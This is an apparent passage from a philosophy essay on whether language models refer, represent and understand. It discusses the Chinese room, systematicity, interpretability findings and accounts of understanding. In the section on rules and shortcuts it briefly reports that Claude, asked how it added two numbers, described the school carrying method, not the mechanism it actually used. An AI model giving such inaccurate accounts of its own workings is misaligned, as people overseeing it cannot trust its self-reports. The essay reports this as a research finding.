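| The reader | A frog's croak might sound like "rain" and reliably come before rain |

Cappelen and Dever propose that a text's meaning depends on what a reader could come to know from it. A frog's croak is a problem for this proposal, because we could learn about the weather from it even though the frog wouldn't be speaking English. The case of a model replying to a random prompt is less convincing. Lederman and Mahowald themselves hold that words put together by chance don't form a meaningful sentence. If so, the prompt wouldn't be a request, and it isn't obvious that the reply would name anyone.

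Lederman and Mahowald offer a simpler solution for anyone who accepts Dennett's view of belief. If we assume that GPT-4 intended "Marion Starlight" to stand for Robespierre, we can explain what it wrote and predict what it would say next, for example that Starlight was born in Arras. On that view, if such predictions are reliable enough, GPT-4 had the intention and bibliotechnism is false. They claim only that such cases are some evidence of intentions, and they did not measure how reliably models can do the task.

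A less ambitious explanation is that the words around the new name, such as "French Revolution", already refer to things, and together they may describe only one person. "Marion Starlight" could then refer to whoever fits the description, much as newspapers used "Jack the Ripper" for whoever had committed certain murders. The name's reference would still come from words that people had used before.

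One could test whether the model had picked someone by stopping the story at different points and having the model reveal the answer many times at each, as in twenty questions. If it says "Robespierre" every time, even when the only clue so far is the eighteenth century, that supports the view that it had picked him. If it sometimes says "Saint-Just", another leader of the Committee who died with Robespierre, then only the story's description narrows down who the name refers to. The answer may be simpler for models that write out their reasoning first. If the reasoning contains "I'll call Robespierre Marion Starlight", then "Marion Starlight" can inherit its reference from "Robespierre".

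That explanation doesn't work if the object is new as well. In their other example, a model draws a picture out of keyboard characters, names the parts and describes the picture using those names. Coding agents do something similar when they create a file, name it and later open it by that name. In Evans's terms, such an agent is arguably a producer of the name, because it can find the file, change it and report what is in it. It is hard for bibliotechnists to deny that these new names refer when a user can open the file and check what the agent said about it.

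### Using a word without understanding much

Even if all of a model's words refer, it may understand very little. Someone who has read only one thing about Peano, and something false, can still refer to him by name. Someone who can't tell a beech from an elm can still say something true about beeches. Lederman and Mahowald note that photocopiers produce meaningful text, so producing it can't require understanding. They are open to the possibility that language models have no understanding.

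This also makes the octopus less of a problem for Mandelkern and Linzen than it first seems. Bender and Koller asked whether the octopus could *learn* what "coconut" means, while Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether the word *has* a meaning when such a learner uses it. That may depend only on where the word came from, so the octopus's signal could refer to coconuts even if the octopus had no idea what a coconut was.

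A word's public meaning therefore meets neither condition in the schema for understanding, which requires internal states with the right content and suitable use of those states. But public meaning does allow a chatbot's sentences to be true or false. If a chatbot tells a driver that a bridge is open when the bridge is closed, the chatbot has given her false information about the bridge, even if none of its internal states was about the bridge.

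## Is representing the world enough to understand it?

A guidebook can be right about a bridge without understanding anything. A chatbot with internal states that represent the bridge would have something the guidebook lacks, but John Searle argued in "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980) that no computer understands anything merely because of the program it runs. He imagined sitting in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters, which he can't read, and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the characters by shape and follows the rules to choose which ones to pass back. The rules are so good that the people outside think a native speaker is answering. Searle is doing what a computer does, but he doesn't understand Chinese.

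Defenders of computer understanding answered that Searle is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer. According to this "systems reply", Searle, the book and the boxes together understand Chinese. Searle responded that he could memorise the book and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

But a man who has memorised the Chinese room's rules might have two systems in his head. If someone handed him a note in Chinese saying that his building was on fire, he would write an alarmed reply but stay where he was, because the rules only govern what he writes. When he says in English that he doesn't understand Chinese, he may be speaking for only one of the systems. Searle's critics still have to explain why the other system understands anything when it only exchanges characters for other characters.

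The "robot reply" gives the program a camera, arms and legs, so that it can, for example, leave a burning building. Searle responded by imagining his room inside the robot. The camera's signals reach him as more Chinese characters, and some of the characters he sends out move the legs, but he doesn't know where the characters come from or what they do.

Fodor, in a commentary published with Searle's article, agreed that running a program isn't enough for understanding, but he thought Searle had dismissed the robot too quickly. He argued that the example shows only that a connection running through a puzzled man with a rule book is the wrong kind of causal link to the world, not that every causal link is. Fodor believed that our own thoughts get their content from causal links. Searle replied that the man would still see only shapes, whatever causal links were added. Fodor later tried to specify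 which links give thoughts their content in his theory of asymmetric dependence.

If Fodor was right, the robot's states could be about fire regardless of what the man inside knows. The robot would then have mental content, as a frog does, but that alone would not amount to understanding.

### What the four theorists add

Each of the four theorists asked for more than content. Dretske wanted a state's meaning to help explain what the system does. Millikan distinguished simple signals, which only prompt a response, from beliefs, which store facts for uses nobody has thought of yet. Dennett looked for a combination of many abilities, such as noticing one's own mistakes and giving reasons. Fodor wanted thoughts made of parts that the thinker can recombine, and researchers have tested neural networks for this more directly than for the other three requirements.

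Fodor observed that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry". He called this systematicity. People can also understand any number of sentences they have never heard. Fodor explained both facts by proposing that thoughts are built like sentences. The thought that Jerry loves Paul has a part for Jerry, a part for Paul and a part for loving, and their arrangement makes Jerry the one who loves. Someone who has these parts can rearrange them to think that Paul loves Jerry.

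The parts of thoughts also make inference possible. A driver who believes "If the bridge is out, the school bus will be late" and learns that the bridge is out can conclude that the bus will be late, because "the bridge is out" occurs in both beliefs. If thoughts had no parts, she would have to learn every such inference separately.

In 1988, Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn presented a dilemma for anyone who hoped to explain the mind with neural networks. Networks spread content over many units and learn from statistics, so nothing in their design guarantees that their states have reusable parts. A network might therefore not be systematic. If it is, Fodor and Pylyshyn argued, it merely implements a classical system of symbols, and the symbols explain why it is systematic.

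A simple calculation shows why the first outcome was a real danger. If a network represented a sentence by adding up one vector for each word, it would give both sentences about Jerry and Paul the same state:

***v**(Jerry) + **v**(loves) + **v**(Paul) = **v**(Paul) + **v**(loves) + **v**(Jerry)*

The second outcome is a problem only for people who want networks to replace the theory of symbols. If the question is whether a network understands, a network that implements recombinable thoughts meets Fodor's requirement.

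### Old words in new structures

Chatbots easily handle new sentences, but they were trained on so much text that it is hard to know how new any sentence is to them. Researchers therefore train models on small artificial datasets and hold back certain combinations for the test. Millière and Buckner report that the results depend on what is new. If a word appeared only as a subject in training and then appears as an object, standard transformers handle it almost perfectly. Yuekun Yao and Alexander Koller found in 2022 that the models failed almost completely when the grammatical structure was new, for example when phrases like "on the table in the kitchen" were nested more deeply than any in training.

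Some of these failures may come from the tests. In 2023, Zhengxuan Wu, Christopher Manning and Christopher Potts argued that models had picked up accidental regularities in how the datasets wrote out the correct answers, such as a structure always appearing in the same position. When they changed the training data to remove these regularities while keeping its meaning, the models did much better on new structures.

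Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni changed the training method instead. In 2023, they trained a transformer on many tiny, randomly generated languages, and it had to work out each one's rules from a few examples. In one language, "dax" might mean a red dot, "wif" a green dot and "dax fep" three red dots. A learner who has understood "fep" will answer "wif fep" with three green dots. The next language gives the words different meanings, so memorising them doesn't help. The network became as accurate as people on new instructions and made some of the same mistakes.

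Critics have found that the system fails on trivial variations of what it learned. Its success also depends on which word is paired with which meaning, and it can't handle more repetitions than appeared in training.

People aren't perfectly systematic either. Many readers get lost in "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died", although it follows a rule they use every day. So a network doesn't have to be perfect, but the kind of mistake it makes matters. Readers lose track of the rat because they run out of memory, and they do better with pencil and paper. A network that applies a rule to one word but not another has a different problem, because the rule is supposed to work for any word.

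Researchers have also looked for reusable parts inside networks. A system of symbols needs variable binding, which means keeping track of what goes with what. Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt reported in 2023 that language models do this with tags. When a model processes a text saying that Jerry lives in Paris and Paul lives in Rome, it adds one vector to its activations for "Jerry" and "Paris" and a different one to those for "Paul" and "Rome". It can then find where Jerry lives by matching the tags. The sum above didn't preserve who loved whom because it put everything into one vector, but a transformer has separate activations for each token, so the tags stay separate.

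This is close to what Fodor wanted, because the model can give Jerry a different tag without changing the rest of his state. But Feng and Steinhardt studied particular binding tasks, and other researchers found similar circuits in transformers trained on artificial data. The findings show that a network can have thoughts with reusable parts, but not how much of a chatbot's behavior depends on such thoughts.

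### Three grades of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz think of understanding as seeing connections, an idea they take from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Their three grades of understanding differ in what a model connects.

Conceptual understanding connects different appearances of one thing. One example is the Golden Gate Bridge pattern that Anthropic's researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the bridge's name in several languages, to descriptions such as "the coloured bridge in SF" and to photographs. Similar bridges and other San Francisco landmarks could activate it weakly, but only the Golden Gate Bridge activated it fully, so it wasn't a general pattern for famous sights.

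State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts. Beckmann and Queloz's main example is Othello-GPT's record of the board, but their follow-up, *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026), discusses a case closer to ordinary knowledge. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked which other symptom to check for in a pregnant patient with a headache, nausea, pain in the upper right of her abdomen and high blood pressure. It suggested visual disturbances, which are a sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition not named in the question.

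The model could have learned only that these words tend to occur together. Researchers at Anthropic traced which internal features activated which others, and found that the symptoms activated a feature for preeclampsia, which then activated features for its other symptoms. The symptoms also activated a feature for bile duct disorders, an alternative diagnosis. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia feature, the model's first suggestion changed to loss of appetite, which fits a bile duct disorder.

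Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule. Beckmann and Queloz's example is the small network that learned to add numbers on a circle. Its circle had 113 positions, so 55 + 71 = 126 goes once round and ends at 13. The network turned each number into an angle, added the angles, and scored every possible answer *c* by how close it was to the point it had reached:

*score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)*

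Here *k* is how many times faster the circle turns than the slowest one. With a slow circle, neighbouring answers get almost the same score. A fast circle separates neighbours, but it also gives high scores to some answers further away. Adding the scores solves both problems, as we can see with an invented pair of circles:

| Answer | *k* = 1 | *k* = 20 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
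| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The real network used five speeds. It learned this method only when the engineers also penalised large weights, which discouraged keeping thousands of memorised sums.

Larger models also reuse rules across subjects. Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B uses the same 28 units to do ordinary addition and to answer questions like "What month is eight months after June?" It treats June as 6, adds 8 to get 14, and turns 14 into February in a later layer.

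A rule like this is impressive, but "principled understanding" may overstate what the network has. The small network can't count apples or explain what a sum is. A pocket calculator also contains a general method for addition, and few people think it understands arithmetic. Unlike the calculator, the network learned its method, which would matter to Dretske. But Beckmann and Queloz's third grade of understanding doesn't require that anything else in the system can use the rule.

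### Rules and shortcuts side by side

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one part of the network estimates that the answer is around 92. Another part uses only the final digits to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together they give 95. But if you ask Claude how it got the answer, it instead describes the method children learn at school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

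Beckmann and Queloz think models normally run many mechanisms of uneven quality at once, all adding their results to the same activations. People can't keep a thousand rules of thumb in mind, so they have to look for a few simple principles. A network has no such limit, and a large number of shortcuts may serve it just as well.

In people, related abilities also tend to occur together. We expect a student who can explain a rhyme scheme to be able to follow it. Marina Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4o could explain that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, but when it completed such a poem, it paired "out" with "soft". When asked whether these words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

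People rely on shortcuts too, and often find that they can't explain a machine they thought they understood. Queloz and Beckmann accept this, but claim that people have learned to combine their partial knowledge, often with pen and paper, well enough that having one ability is decent evidence of having another. Such evidence is much weaker in current models.

A model can fail even when part of it computes the right answer. Researchers found a circuit that correctly judges whether an argument is logically valid, but other mechanisms outweigh it when the premises sound absurd. In another experiment, language models failed at matching brackets until researchers strengthened the models' reliable mechanisms, which raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

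The same may be true of the taxi networks whose routes implied streets that don't exist. In an unpublished study, Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas report finding an accurate map of Manhattan in such a network's activations. On long routes and forced detours, the network represents its position on the map too weakly, so a wrong intersection can become active and the network proposes an impossible turn. If this is right, the network represents the streets correctly but misrepresents where it is.

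Good performance can also be misleading. A version of GPT-2 reliably classified film reviews as positive or negative, but it did so partly by using actors' names. Replacing a name often reversed the classification.

Queloz and Beckmann conclude that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if its output comes from "sound circuitry". By this they mean mechanisms that match the structure of the subject closely enough for the task, are activated correctly in that case, and control the output. These mechanisms can be a group of shortcuts that work only in combination, and different groups can produce the output on different occasions. A model's understanding can also be deep but have little influence on its behaviour, as in the networks that failed at matching brackets.

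Queloz and Beckmann argue that we need a concept like this because we have to decide when to trust a model. A doctor may know that a model scores 95% on a test of diagnosis, but she can't tell from that score whether to believe it about an unusual patient. She has to ask whether the model's answer depends on how the disease works or on superficial cues. According to Queloz and Beckmann, she is then asking whether the model understands, even if she avoids the word.

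But we also trust calculators because of how they work inside, and a calculator seems to meet the definition for addition. Queloz and Beckmann could accept that it understands addition, or add a further requirement. The definition also assumes that we have an independent reason to interpret the model's states as about, say, preeclampsia. It covers suitable use, the second condition in the schema for understanding, in detail, but leaves the first, content, to theories like those of Dretske and Millikan.

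### The computer made of dominoes

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system could have a perfect model of some process, always use it correctly, and still miss the explanation. They use "world model" to mean internal representations of objects, their states and the rules by which these states change.

The first case comes from Douglas Hofstadter, who imagined a computer built from dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, you put 641 dominoes in a row and tip over the first. The falling dominoes set off tests for one possible divisor after another. One line of dominoes falls if a test finds a divisor, and a different line falls if none does.

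With 641, the first of these lines stays up because 641 is prime. That explanation also tells you what would happen with 643, which is prime, or 642, which isn't, and it would apply equally to a machine with a completely different layout. A system that tracks every domino can correctly say that the first domino in the line didn't fall because the one before it didn't, and so on back to the start, and still miss this explanation. Dennett's Martian, who could predict every particle's path, missed the pattern of belief in much the same way.

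Their second case is mathematical proof. Henri Poincaré observed that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi's most striking example is Don Zagier's one-sentence proof that any prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. Take 13. The proof considers all the ways of choosing positive whole numbers *x*, *y* and *z* so that:

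*x² + 4yz = 13*

There are three triples: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). For any such prime, Zagier gives a complicated rule that pairs up the triples and leaves exactly one over, so their number is odd. He then pairs them more simply, by swapping *y* and *z*. An odd number of triples can't all have partners, so in at least one of them *y* and *z* must be equal. For 13, that triple is (3, 1, 1), which gives 13 = 3² + 2².

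Anyone patient enough can check that the complicated rule works, but it is much harder to see why anybody would have thought of it. Gupta and Pruthi say that a system that only tracks the steps can't identify which step contains the main idea, explain why the set of triples was a natural choice, or summarise the strategy.

Their third case is Niels Bohr's 1913 theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. When an electron jumps to a lower orbit, the atom gives off light whose frequency *f* depends on the difference in energy, where *h* is a constant:

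*hf = E(outer) − E(inner)*

Karl Popper held that nobody understands Bohr's theory of the atom without knowing what problem it was meant to solve. Heated gases give off light at a few sharp frequencies, whereas the older physics predicted a continuous range. The theory's strange restriction on electron orbits makes sense only as an answer to that problem. On Popper's view, a system could simulate every jump between orbits correctly without understanding the theory.

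### Would a richer representation help?

An obvious reply is that the system could represent that 641 is prime as well as which dominoes are standing. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if we may add any state we like, no failure could count against the theory, and we would be building understanding into the states that were supposed to explain it.

This need not be a problem, because experiments can look for the states and philosophers don't have to add them by hand. Researchers could train a network to predict the dominoes, then search for a state that has one value for 641 and 643 and another for 642. They could switch that value and see whether the network then predicts that the other line will fall. The state might still mean only "this line will fall", so they should also check whether the network uses it when a different machine tests the same numbers. If they found no such state, that would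 count against the claim that the network represents primes. The preeclampsia feature passed a test of this sort, and it represents a cause that appears nowhere in the text.

Richer content helps less with the other two cases. A chatbot's training text probably states many times that Bohr was trying to explain sharp lines in the light from gases. But a student who has only memorised that sentence doesn't yet understand the theory. We would also expect her to say, for example, which part of it would become pointless if the light had turned out to be continuous. So a system needs to represent the problem as well as the orbits, and to reason from one to the other. Gupta and Pruthi argue against the idea that understanding consists only of tracking states, and the cases about proofs and atoms support them on that. They don't deny that AI systems might come to do the reasoning these cases require.

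### Understanding without states about the world

The 2026 ICML paper *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that a chatbot's states represent people's beliefs and not the world. It also argues that a system doesn't need states directed at the world to understand. If so, a model could understand preeclampsia even if its states represented only what doctors believe about it.

The idea has some support, since a model that tracks doctors' beliefs will be right whenever the doctors are. But physicians once believed that bleeding patients cured fevers. When a bled patient gets worse, someone thinking about fevers has a reason to change her mind about bleeding, while a historian who studies only the physicians' beliefs learns nothing new about those beliefs. We could test for this difference in a model by giving it good evidence against something most experts believe and checking whether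 it changes its predictions about patients or only reports what the experts say.

A system may also be unable to represent beliefs about a disease without representing the disease. To know what doctors believe about preeclampsia, you have to know what their beliefs are about. A model could perhaps avoid this by representing only the sentences that doctors accept, but then it would understand what doctors say and might not understand the disease.

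### Understanding as a place in a practice

Some philosophers think it is a mistake to look for understanding inside a system. In one of Wittgenstein's examples, a pupil learning to add 2 writes the right numbers up to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008 and 1,012 and insists that he is going on in the same way. His answers up to 1,000 fit both the rule he is now following and the one his teacher meant. A formula in his head wouldn't settle which rule he is following, because he could misapply the formula too. On one reading of Wittgenstein, the pupil is wrong because of how people correct each other's addition, so nothing inside him could make him wrong by itself.

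Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, applies this thought to language models, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, asserting something means taking on a commitment. Others can ask for your reasons, and if you have none, you lose the right to keep saying it. A chatbot produces sentences, but people decide whether they are correct and answer for the consequences. Fenoglio holds that better models won't change this, because they would still lack a position among people who hold each other to account. No behaviour can prove that a system has such a position. He leaves open whether future institutions could give one to a machine.

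Fenoglio is right that a chatbot loses nothing when it apologises for a mistake. But someone can understand a subject without being accountable. A retired engineer whom nobody consults any more understands bridges as well as she did before. Fenoglio could reply that other engineers taught and corrected her. That reply would make understanding depend on how she learned, and people's corrections also shape a chatbot in post-training.

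The example of the pupil is harder to dismiss, because it raises the problem of error that theories of content set out to solve. Millikan would answer that a history of selection can set a standard without anyone enforcing it, as it does for the bee's dance. But she would also have to explain why that history makes adding 2 the standard rather than the pupil's rule, when both fit every number he wrote up to 1,000. If history can't settle such questions, some of them have no answer until people agree on one.

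### Which thing would understand?

Someone who is convinced that there is understanding somewhere in a chatbot still has to say which part of the system, or whether the whole system, understands. Coelho Mollo and Millière raise the same question about representational content. An AI agent may combine a language model with stored notes, a search engine and programs that run its code. The states with content could belong to the model, to a part of the system that makes plans, or to the whole system over time.

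A network's weights are the same in every conversation. They contain whatever the network has learned about hydraulics, so asking whether it understands hydraulics is mostly asking about its weights. But if you tell a chatbot that a crew has repaired a bridge, only the activations in your conversation contain that information. Another copy of the same network may be telling someone else that the bridge is closed. If anything understands the situation at the bridge, it is the network as it runs in your conversation.

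For longer tasks, even a whole conversation may be too small a unit to judge for understanding. An agent that has worked on a program for weeks may keep its plans and the reasons for them in a file. Without the file, it can still write code, but it no longer has the reasons for the program's design. By the standard of suitable use, the network and the file together understand the program, much as the man and his rule book together understand Chinese according to the systems reply.

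Adding something to a network can also bring out what is already in it. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2026) compared a model trained to reason in steps with the base model it came from. The base model already had patterns of activation for moves such as planning, checking and going back, but it didn't reliably make these moves at the right time. The researchers added a small classifier that chose the next move and shifted the base model's activations towards it. This closed most of the performance gap between the two models. On Queloz and Beckmann's account, the base model and classifier together would understand problems that the base model alone does not, although the classifier contains no knowledge of those problems.

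Something a system consults need not become part of what understands. Searle's two versions of the room help to show where the limit lies. When he memorises the rule book, it moves from his desk into his head and his answers stay the same, so its location can't matter much. How the parts work together matters more. A file that an agent wrote, keeps up to date and checks before each decision serves as its memory, while a web page that it reads once is something it has learned from, as the driver learned from the sign.
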